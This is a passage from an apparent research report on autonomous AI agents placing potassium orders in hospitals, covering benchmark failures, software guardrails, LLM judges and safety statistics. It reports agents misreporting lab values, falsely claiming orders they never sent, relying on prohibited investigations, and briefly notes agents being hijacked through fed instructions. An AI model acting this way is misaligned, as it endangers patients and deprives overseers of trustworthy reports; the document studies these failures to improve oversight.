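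Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Both models are small and stored at low precision to fit on an ordinary graphics card, and average pass rates ranged from 18% to 31%. The agents also used MedAgentBench's original design, without the better tools that Chen and colleagues added. When an agent passed every run of a task, the clinical content of its orders never changed. Its orders differed in only two of these tasks, and only in the wording of a label attached to the same procedure code. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but it gives no evidence that good agents' successful orders vary. A leading model might show none of these differences, but nobody seems to have tested one in this way.

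Low precision doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. When the team reran Qwen at a temperature of 0.7 with its numbers stored more precisely, its orders still differed between runs on the ten tasks where they had differed before. In all ten, the agent now placed an order in some runs but not in others, compared with four previously.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely word, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will repeat its orders. In the team's tests, 20 identical requests produced identical text in all 12 conditions when the server handled one request at a time. When the server handled other requests at the same time, as a hospital's would, the text varied in four of the 12. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process requests together, and a tiny difference can change which word is most likely. The variation was small, and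 in one example three different replies recommended the same action.

### Orders that never take effect

Some of Llama's and Qwen's orders would have failed because the agent sent them to the wrong address. A FHIR server has a separate address for each kind of record, such as medication orders or requests for tests and referrals. The agents used the right address in some runs and the server's general address in others. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same request to both addresses on the server that MedAgentBench uses. The server created the order at the specific address but returned an error at the general one.

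MedAgentBench reports success for any readable request without carrying it out, so an agent that sends an order to an address the server would reject never learns of the mistake. In a real hospital, the agent would receive an error and could try again, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would. None of the 251 passing runs had sent an order to such an address, so this flaw did not inflate the scores.

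Chen and colleagues' newer tools build the requests automatically, which should prevent most of these address errors, but an agent might still end a task without placing the order. In the 26 tasks where Llama at 0.7 ordered in only some runs, 72 runs contained no order. The agent declared the task finished in 61 of them, sent an unreadable request in seven, and ran out of rounds in four. Some of the 61 may have been correct, because several task families include patients who need nothing, but the study doesn't separate correct runs from omissions.

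### Another patient's record

An agent can also choose the right treatment but give it to the wrong patient. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, also led by Klang, used data from emergency department visits in MIMIC-IV to test whether agents notice when a record's identifying details don't match. The agents had to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into a patient's record, and they could write "UNKNOWN" or decline if they were unsure.

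Each agent received records of ten visits by the same patient. In the altered versions, one visit had another patient's header, a medical record number with one digit changed, or a different age for the patient. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total.

GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs but never detected a changed record number or age. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and less than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out a response in 12.6% of cases. The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* reports that the agents generally copied the codes accurately, but into the wrong patient's record. It adds that human verification would flag a one-digit change. That is plausible for a nurse comparing a wristband with a label, but less so for someone copying hundreds of codes.

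These models are no longer the newest, and copying diagnosis codes is not the same as ordering a drug. An agent replacing potassium would usually request results by patient number, which makes some mix-ups less likely. But if the server returned the heart failure patient's 3.1 in reply to a request for the dialysis patient's result, the value would look ordinary. The agent could calculate the right dose for that value and order it for someone whose kidneys can't remove the potassium.

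Some newer agents also act without enough evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 25 clinical scenarios using 750 real patient cases. Every system gave a definite answer more often than the evidence allowed. For some systems, up to one in five correct answers relied on an investigation the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A success rate would count those answers as correct, much as MedAgentBench's grader passed agents that had never looked up the potassium result.

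### When the tools fail

Agents notice a tool's failure much more often when the tool returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models on non-clinical tasks, in 1,920 trials with deliberate faults. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. The 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because in 26.8% of trials agents also reported problems that didn't exist. Asking them to check the result after every tool call did not close the gap. A potassium reading of 4.1 that should be 3.1 is harder to notice than a server error, because 4.1 is a normal level that needs no treatment.

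*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in medical records. MedToolFault adds faults to MedAgentBench tasks and checks the record afterward. A run succeeds only if the agent gives the right answer, makes every required change and makes no forbidden one, such as a duplicate order. MedGuard is software between the agent and the record system that is meant to correct the faults. The table gives potassium examples of MedToolFault's six kinds of fault.

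| Fault | What could happen with potassium | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects the agent's search for results | Looks up the accepted search term and corrects the request |
| Temporary error | The server returns an error instead of a result | Retries a limited number of times |
| Old or incomplete data | Yesterday's 3.6 appears as the latest result | Fetches the official results, including any further pages |
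| Wrong patient | The reply contains another patient's potassium | Checks the patient reference and reads the record again |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary value differs from the final one | Keeps the finalized result |
| Unclear outcome | An order times out, and the server may or may not have saved it | Compares the orders on record before and after |

The team first tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes, on 255 tasks. With faults added, the models failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the time on the tasks each could complete when every tool worked. MedGuard raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers chose which faults to add and how often, so these figures don't predict how often an agent would fail in a real hospital.

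The timeout is probably the most dangerous fault for potassium. Suppose the agent orders 40 mEq and receives a message that the outcome is unknown. If the server saved the order and the agent sends it again, the record contains 80 mEq. If the server didn't save it and the agent moves on, the patient doesn't get the dose. The message is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use medical knowledge to work out which one occurred and has to check the record.

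MedGuard does this by listing matching orders before it sends a new one and again after a timeout. If exactly one new order has appeared, it treats the order as placed. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more. In 60 timeouts where the server had saved the order, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode created 51 duplicates with software that retried every failed request, five with no added software, and none with MedGuard.

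The method assumes that nobody else is placing the same order and that a saved order shows up immediately. Hospital records don't guarantee either. When the researchers briefly hid a saved order from MedGuard's check, all four models they tested failed all 60 attempts. When another user placed a matching order at the same time, as a night doctor might on a ward, gpt-oss 20B succeeded in only 60 of 120 attempts, up from three without MedGuard.

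Telling agents to be careful worked less well. In a separate comparison, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a checklist for verifying patient identity, evidence and the outcome of each order.

| Success rate with faults | No help | Checklist | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

The checklist clearly helped only Ministral. With a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. The checklist's limited effect, like the result in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on instructions alone to make an agent check its work. But all of these models are small, and a leading model might follow the checklist better.

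A higher success rate did not always mean fewer harmful changes. In 202 runs with faults where the task required a change to the record, MedGuard reduced the number of runs with forbidden changes from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B, but increased it from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. This may be because weak models completed more orders with MedGuard's help, including more wrong ones.

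On another set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B made forbidden changes in 12 of the 435 runs that required action. MedGuard eliminated these changes, but the model's successes across the whole set fell from 481 to 297 of 732 runs. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the model kept sending the same invalid requests and often never placed the order. A hospital that counted only dangerous orders would have recorded an improvement, even though more patients would have gone untreated.

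## Could automatic checks do the work of the human reviewer?

Automatic checks could probably take over the routine parts of reviewing a potassium order, such as comparing the dose with a limit, confirming the patient's identity and looking up kidney function. People do these things less reliably than one might hope. In one test, fixed rules and language models together caught 97% of the errors a researcher had planted in agents' work, but most of those errors were fairly obvious, such as a dose ten times too high. It is much less clear whether software would catch an ordinary dose ordered for a patient who shouldn't get it.

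### How well people catch errors

Hospital ordering software already warns doctors about risky drug orders, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023 and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those that warned of life-threatening reactions.

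Doctors are right to ignore many of these warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, although the researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. But doctors often wrongly override kidney warnings, which matter most for potassium. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts, and that only 85 of the 289 overrides it reviewed (29.4%) were appropriate. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 of the alerts overrode 90.5%. Doctors who see many useless warnings may well stop reading the useful ones.

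Pharmacists catch many problems. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation* counted 14,144 interventions by 52 pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah over three months, or about one for every 11 inpatient orders. This count leaves out the problems they missed. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese center that prepares intravenous drugs, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. In the control group, they found problems the software had missed in 0.24% of about 39,800 prescriptions. When the center gave pharmacists a more active role, they found such problems in 1% of a similar number, including 46 wrong doses, compared with 15 in the control group. Unless the second batch was really worse, pharmacists in the control group missed about three-quarters of the problems they could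 have found.

A pharmacist who finds a problem still has to persuade the doctor. *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay* cites earlier work by the same team in which prescribers overrode 70% of pharmacists' alerts.

Nurses are the last check, and they are good at noticing an incomplete order. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* reports that more than half of prescriptions in one intensive care unit contained an error, usually a missing detail such as the route, and that nurses intercepted 93% of the errors. They are worse at catching errors when the order looks complete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, only 60% of staff noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. When they were supposed to double-check a dose, they typically carried out only one of the seven steps.

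None of these people was reviewing an AI's work. The closest evidence comes from doctors who approve AI-written replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Doctors may be just as quick to approve a potassium order that an agent has already filled in.

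Careful human review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of dictation software, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are especially hard to spot because the editor has to notice something that isn't there. A doctor who approves an agent's orders one by one is therefore likely to miss omissions, which are also the errors that most worry a hospital when nobody reviews the orders.

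### The argument for removing the doctor

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that a doctor's review will soon make AI's decisions worse (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, JAMA, August 2026). They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five kinds of mental work, including choosing tests and prescribing according to guidelines. In their view, once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who step in to correct it will do more harm than good. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which offers medical care using AI (*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, Medical Economics, 2026).

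The essay relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Combining humans with AI improved results where the humans were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, pooling 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results varied enormously between experiments, so it can't be used to predict what would happen with potassium.

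Emanuel gives the reason in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be introducing an error than removing one. The point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a share *e* of the agent's orders is wrong, and that the reviewer fixes a share *c* of the wrong orders but spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Then:

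errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Suppose the agent gets a share e of its orders wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share c of the wrong orders but spoils a share s of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × s. If the agent gets a third of its orders wrong and the reviewer fixes half of those, the reviewer could spoil almost a quarter of the right orders and still reduce errors. At an error rate of 2%, the same reviewer can spoil only about 1% of the right orders. At 0.1%, the limit is one right order in 2,000, which a tired doctor could easily exceed.

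The argument is therefore sound for a good enough agent. But GPT-5-chat got about a third of its answers wrong on the 20 potassium cases even with written principles, which is at the other end of this range. Newer models' error rates may be much closer to 2%. The formula also counts all errors equally. If a doctor wrongly cancels ten tablets for patients with a potassium of 3.4 and correctly stops one infusion for a dialysis patient, the number of errors goes up, but the patients are almost certainly safer.

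How the doctor and the AI share the work matters too. A team led by Liu pooled 52 healthcare studies, and according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other, as happens when a doctor signs an agent's finished order. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams also tended to do better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. Both findings suggest that a hospital shouldn't judge human oversight by its weakest form, a doctor clicking through a list of orders.

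Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects to what the essay's evidence measures. Hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to count, such as how often staff follow a guideline, and have often found that patients did no better. Ranji argues that studies of medical AI repeat this mistake by scoring diagnoses and test choices, often with simulated patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly called the essay's claim unproven, and Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real care.

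Ranji's example is a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. About half of the 103 clinicians had a language model that commented on their notes as they worked. Those clinicians more often recorded a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within two weeks in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

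The Kenyan trial also gives Emanuel some support. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716. Patients might have done better if the advice had taken effect automatically, but so would the risk have grown, because the panel rated 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and those would have taken effect too. The trial never tested the model acting alone, so we don't know whether patients would have benefited overall.

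Ranji's objection is hard to avoid for potassium. An agent could bring every patient's level to 4.0 within hours and score very well on a hospital's dashboard, but the evidence that treating mildly low potassium prevents arrhythmias is weak.

In the most relevant trial in the JAMA essay, patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. According to Medical Economics, they reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under doctors' usual care took more than 56. The trial compared the AI with usual care, not with doctors checking the AI's doses, so it doesn't show that a check would have made the results worse.

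Devin Mann and Paul Testa, who lead health informatics at NYU Langone Health, expect something similar for blood pressure drugs. Their program has an AI assistant for patients who measure their blood pressure at home, but a human still approves each dose change. In MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*, Mann says no human will be doing this in five years, and Testa sees no reason why one should. Reaching the right dose now takes six to nine months, mostly because each small change has to wait for an appointment. Most of the reasons this is plausible for blood pressure don't apply to potassium on a ward. Blood pressure patients can take a reading whenever they like, and faster dose changes could save them months, whereas faster potassium correction would save only the few hours between a morning result and the ward round.

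John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, rejects the idea of replacing the human reviewer. "Physicians have to be in the loop," he told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Probably few would, but correcting a potassium of 3.4 in a stable patient is a very different case.

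### Fixed limits on what an agent can order

A hospital that removed the doctor's review could put ordinary software between the agent and the record system to test each proposed order against fixed conditions before it took effect. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design of this kind. Its rules approve an action, send it back for revision, veto it, or pass it to a person. The agent can't change the rules, and they can never approve a case with unresolved uncertainty. Wu and colleagues have run parts of the design on old hospital records but not in live care, and they don't claim that it improves safety.

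For potassium, six simple safeguards would cover a lot of ground.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Write access only for listed drugs, such as potassium tablets | An order for an infusion, or for digoxin | The right drug for the wrong reason |
| A dose cap, such as 40 mEq at once and 80 in a day | 400 mEq instead of 40 | 40 mEq for someone who needs none; 4 mEq instead of 40 |
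| A kidney test within the last 24 hours, above a set limit | An order for a patient with known kidney failure | An order for a patient whose kidneys failed after the test |
| Two matching patient identifiers | An order based on another patient's result | A blood tube that someone labeled with the wrong name |
| A block on duplicate orders | A second 40 mEq after a timeout | A duplicate of an order that exists only as free text |
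| A halt when data are missing | A dose chosen without a creatinine result | A dose based on a result that is present but wrong |

The dose cap needs the most care. If it applies to each order separately, an agent can get around it by placing several orders, so the software has to add up all the potassium the patient has received that day, including potassium in drips. Where to set the cap is a medical decision.

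The identity check works only if the two identifiers come from different sources. If an agent opens the wrong record and copies both the name and the number from it, the two will match. The software should instead compare the patient on the order with the patient on the laboratory result that prompted it. Hospitals can also find wrong-patient orders afterward. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, found that one of the main methods is to search for orders that a prescriber withdraws and then places for another patient. That method depends on prescribers noticing their own mistakes, which the agents that Klang and colleagues tested rarely did.

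If the kidney check relies on the agent's report, the agent might state that creatinine is normal without having looked. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which uses prescribing as one of its examples, proposes a stricter check in which independent systems must confirm each required fact before a prescription can go ahead. Each confirmation carries a digital signature and an expiry time, and the agent can request one but can't write it. For potassium, the laboratory system would confirm the creatinine value, and a confirmation from the day before would have expired.

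Limiting an agent's access also protects against security breaches. In Bettelheim's *Health care's emerging risk* (2026), security specialists warn that an outsider could take over an agent by feeding it instructions, and that an agent with broad access could then change doctors' orders. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata's chief medical officer suggests giving an agent permission for one task for a limited time. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but it seems sensible, since an agent that can order only potassium tablets can do much less damage than one that can order anything.

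These safeguards may work better on an agent than similar ones do on doctors. A doctor can click past a kidney warning, but a hospital can turn the same warning into a block that the agent can't override. The hospital has to choose its blocks carefully, because if only 7% of existing alerts are relevant, turning all of them into blocks would mostly stop good orders.

When the software stops an order because the creatinine is missing, the patient still has a potassium of 3.1 that hasn't been treated. Each time this happens, the software therefore needs to alert a named person and set a deadline for responding. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) includes fallback routes of this kind for timeouts and exceptions, along with checks that inputs are complete and within range.

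None of the six safeguards can catch an omission, because each one only checks orders that exist. A hospital would need a separate program that checks laboratory results. It could list every potassium result below 3.5 that, after an hour, say, has neither an order nor a recorded reason for waiting. This program would be easy to build and would catch a forgotten patient more reliably than a pharmacist who sees only orders, but it would miss cases where the agent had recorded a poor reason for waiting.

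Some orders would pass every check and still harm the patient. Suppose a patient has a crush injury, a potassium of 3.1 and a normal creatinine from a few hours ago, and the injury is recorded only in the emergency doctor's note. An order for 40 mEq of potassium by mouth is on the list, under the cap, for the right patient, not a duplicate, and supported by a recent kidney test. Vanderbilt's nurses would exclude this patient, but software could do so only if a person or program read the note.

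### A second model as the judge

The automatic check could be an LLM judge, a second language model that reads what an agent did and decides whether it was safe and correct. Ghafouri tested such judges on MedAgentBench in the study mentioned earlier. Ghafouri made copies of 193 correct runs and planted one error in each copy, which produced 416 faulty runs with eight types of error. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

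A judge that calls everything unsafe would catch every error, so Ghafouri subtracted the false alarms:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0.

Automatic judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer scored almost exactly 0 on errors that left the answer unchanged, because runs with these errors looked identical to correct ones. They also flagged 56% of the correct runs. When the judges could also see the agent's requests to the record system, they scored 0.46 to 0.49 on these errors. When they could see the system's replies as well, they scored 0.81 and flagged only 7% of the correct runs.

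Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered their score on detecting misreported values by 0.18. A fluent explanation of why a value of 3.9 needs no treatment may distract the judge from the 3.1 in the record. A hospital that uses a judge should probably give it the data without the agent's reasoning.

The next table compares Ghafouri's rule-based checker, which used the full record, with the majority vote of the six judges when given everything, including the reasoning. The examples show what each error could look like with potassium.

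| Planted error | Example | Number | Caught by checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The order goes into another patient's record | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 400 mEq or 4 mEq instead of 40 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 40 mg instead of 40 mEq | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | No order at 3.1, or an order at 4.1 | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped check | An order without looking up the potassium | 38 | 100% | 95% |
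| Misreported value | The agent reads 3.1 and reports 4.1 | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| False claim of completion | The agent reports an order it never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | An order for a different drug or test | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97%. The checker had no rule for wrong codes and missed all 60, but the judges caught every one. The judges were weaker on missing steps, which the checker caught every time. A hospital could also write more rules, such as a list of permitted codes, which would stop many wrong-drug orders without a language model.

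For every type of error except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught all the cases. The dozen or so errors that both missed must therefore all have been misreported values, roughly one in five of that type. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a problem. A misreported value may do no harm if the agent's order is right, but if the agent records a potassium of 3.1 as 4.1 in its note, the next doctor has no reason to check it again.

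In the most alarming misses, MedGemma 27B failed to flag four of the nine planted tenfold overdoses that Ghafouri's rules placed in the highest category of harm. MedGemma is a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training. The ordinary Gemma 3 and the other four judges flagged all nine. MedGemma would have been the wrong choice here, though a hospital might naturally pick it because of its medical training. A dose cap would have stopped an order for 400 mEq whichever judge the hospital used.

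Combining all six judges raised the score only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

### When most warnings are false

In Ghafouri's test, more than two-thirds of the runs contained an error. In a hospital with a decent agent, errors would be rare, and a judge's warnings would then mean much less. The best judge caught 85% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the correct ones. Over 10,000 orders, the results would be:

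| | 1% of orders faulty | 5% of orders faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty orders flagged | 85 | 425 |
| Correct orders flagged | about 257 | about 247 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 25% | 63% |
| Faulty orders missed | 15 | 75 |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the warnings will be false. If 1% of its orders were faulty, three out of four warnings would be false, and if only 0.1% were faulty, about 97% would be.

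Even so, at the 1% rate a clinician would review only about 342 of the 10,000 orders, which keeps most of the labor saving. The warnings would be right a quarter of the time, while reviewers found the medication alerts relevant only 7% of the time. But clinicians may learn to dismiss these warnings too. If they overrode half of the correct ones, 57 or 58 of the 100 faulty orders would reach patients, instead of 15.

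A hospital could instead let the judge block orders without calling anyone. That would stop 85 faulty orders and about 257 correct ones. Patients with mild cases whose correct orders were blocked would probably come to no harm if they were tested again the next day. But a patient with a potassium of 2.6 shouldn't wait that long, so even this arrangement needs a person for urgent cases.

Adding the rule-based checker would catch more errors, but the study cannot show how many false alarms it would add. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed the checker, so the checker could not wrongly flag a correct run. On a ward, it would certainly flag some orders that are unusual but reasonable.

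### What the planted errors leave out

The 97% applies to single, artificial errors in short tasks on one simulated record system. Real agents can make several mistakes at once, and one can hide another. For instance, if an agent opens the wrong patient's record and reports its values accurately, its account will still be consistent. The medication errors are the most artificial part of the study, since nearly all the correct drug orders that Ghafouri altered came from scripts. The study included only 18 dose errors, all wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody tested whether the judges would notice 80 mEq where 40 was right, or 40 mEq for a patient on dialysis. Those errors are closer to the ones GPT-5-chat made, and fixed limits are less likely to stop them.

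The severity ratings are also provisional, because they come from rules and no clinician reviewed them. In the study of potassium errors described earlier, specialists barely agreed on how serious a wrong dose was, so clinicians might well have rated these errors differently.

Omissions may also be harder to catch than the table suggests. The judges did fairly well on them here, but they could compare the agent's actions with MedAgentBench's explicit instructions, which an agent on a ward may not have. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which judges checking AI-written clinical notes spotted added or altered content but did little better than chance at noticing what was missing.

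A judge of this kind also sees only the part of the record that the agent retrieved. If the agent ordering potassium for the patient with the crush injury never opened the emergency doctor's note, the note isn't in the run, and the judge will consider the dose sensible for a potassium of 3.1. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to search the record itself. It would then be doing much the same job as the agent and might miss the same things.

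## How reliable would an agent have to be, and how could that be shown?

An agent that got 95% of its potassium orders right could still make ten mistakes a day in a large hospital. Average accuracy matters less than how often the agent places an order that could kill someone, which is much harder to measure. To show that dangerous orders are rarer than one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 graded cases with no dangerous orders. Utah requires far fewer cases in its current test of AI that renews prescriptions, but renewing a prescription is easier than choosing a dose.

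### What 95% accuracy would mean

Chen and colleagues write that clinical agents need more than 95% accuracy to keep patients safe and to avoid inappropriate drug orders, unnecessary cancellations and delays. They give no calculation or citation with this figure, so it is best read as a rough judgment. Their agent exceeds 95% on MedAgentBench only with its memory switched on (98%, against 91% without).

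Suppose that 200 patients a day (73,000 a year) need potassium in a large hospital, and that each wrong or missing order counts as one error.

| Accuracy | Errors per year | About how often |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,650 | 10 a day |
| 98% | 1,460 | 4 a day |
| 99.9% | 73 | One every 5 days |
| 99.99% | 7 | One every 50 days |

Chen and colleagues' agent scored 88.67% on the 300 new tasks, which were a fairer test. If it did no better on potassium, it would make about 23 errors a day.

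The table leaves out patients who need no treatment. If the laboratory measured 1,000 potassium levels a day and 200 were low, the agent could also treat any of the other 800 patients unnecessarily. Even if it were right about 99.9% of them, it would wrongly treat almost one patient a day on average.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Two agents could both be 98% accurate, one because it fails to order 1,460 repeat blood tests a year, and the other because it fails to order 1,400 and orders 60 full doses for dialysis patients. The second is more dangerous, so a hospital needs a separate limit for dangerous errors, with a written definition. For potassium, the definition might include any dose above the daily maximum, any infusion above the hospital's maximum rate, and any potassium for a patient with failing kidneys unless a doctor is involved. It should also include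 failing to act on a level below 2.5, because otherwise an agent could meet the limit by ordering nothing.

A limit of one dangerous order in 10,000 would still allow about seven a year at this hospital. Pharmacists and nurses would probably stop some of them. Whether seven is too many depends largely on how many such orders doctors place now.

### How often people get it wrong

People often make errors with potassium. In the studies described earlier, staff missed between about 4% and 18% of needed doses, and nurses in one audit departed from the rules for 21.5% of doses. An agent that followed the rules 95% of the time would do better than most of these staff. But some of the departures were probably good judgment, and the rates count trivial and serious errors alike, so an agent with fewer errors could still be more dangerous.

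Overcorrection is easier to compare because it is measured by a blood level, but the Swiss and Dutch figures are still hard to compare. Of the Swiss patients with low potassium, 24.4% overshot into hyperkalemia, while 4.8% of later blood tests in Groningen showed high potassium after GRIP-II was introduced. A hospital can't use either figure as its baseline, because one is a percentage of patients and the other a percentage of tests, and the patients also differed.

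The hospital could instead measure its own baseline. It would collect the doctors' orders and the agent's orders for the same patients, remove any sign of who wrote which, and ask pharmacists and doctors from other wards to grade both. This would also show how much the graders agree, which matters because specialists in the study of reported errors described earlier barely agreed on how serious a wrong potassium dose was.

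### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose that a share *p* of the agent's orders is dangerous and that clinicians grade *n* of them. If errors are independent, the chance that all *n* orders are safe is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate could still be above the bound, but a clean run this long would then happen less than one time in 20.

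| Cases with no dangerous order | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

Ghafouri counts only three tasks in MedAgentBench that require a drug order. An agent could get all three right and still be wrong on as many as 63% of such orders. An agent handling 200 orders a day would take 150 days to reach 30,000.

The hospital would often need more than 30,000 cases. One dangerous order in 30,000 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases in total, with no further dangerous orders. An agent also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, it would complete 30,000 cases without a dangerous order only 22% of the time. At one in 100,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

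The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the patients the agent will treat. If 2% of the 30,000 patients were on dialysis, the test would include only 600 of them, and the upper bound for dialysis patients would be 0.5%, or one in 200. It might include no one with a new crush injury. Testers should therefore add cases built around known hazards, such as a crush injury recorded only in a note, or a dose given after the blood draw. These cases can expose an error the agent makes every time, though they can't show how often the error would happen on a ward.

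The calculation is also valid only if graders notice every dangerous order. If they notice only half, finding none in 30,000 cases supports an upper limit of two dangerous orders per 10,000 cases.

Fixed software limits can reduce some of this testing. A program that blocks any single dose above 40 mEq is simple enough to test on every possible dose, so a hospital can show that it blocks a 400 mEq order without sampling thousands of orders. The hospital still needs the large sample to test for errors that fixed limits can't detect, such as ordering 40 mEq for the wrong patient.

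### What existing pilots require

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI system. One company, Legion, is testing a system that renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, under conditions set by the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctors review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and they must agree with the AI's decision in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription has been sent, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks.

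These conditions would stop a poor system. If doctors agreed with an AI only 95% of the time, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the first 250 cases with no more than the four disagreements the rule allows. But the conditions can't rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 1,250 renewals were dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals would be 0.24%, or about one in 400. At a hospital with 200 potassium orders a day, that rate would mean roughly one dangerous order every two days.

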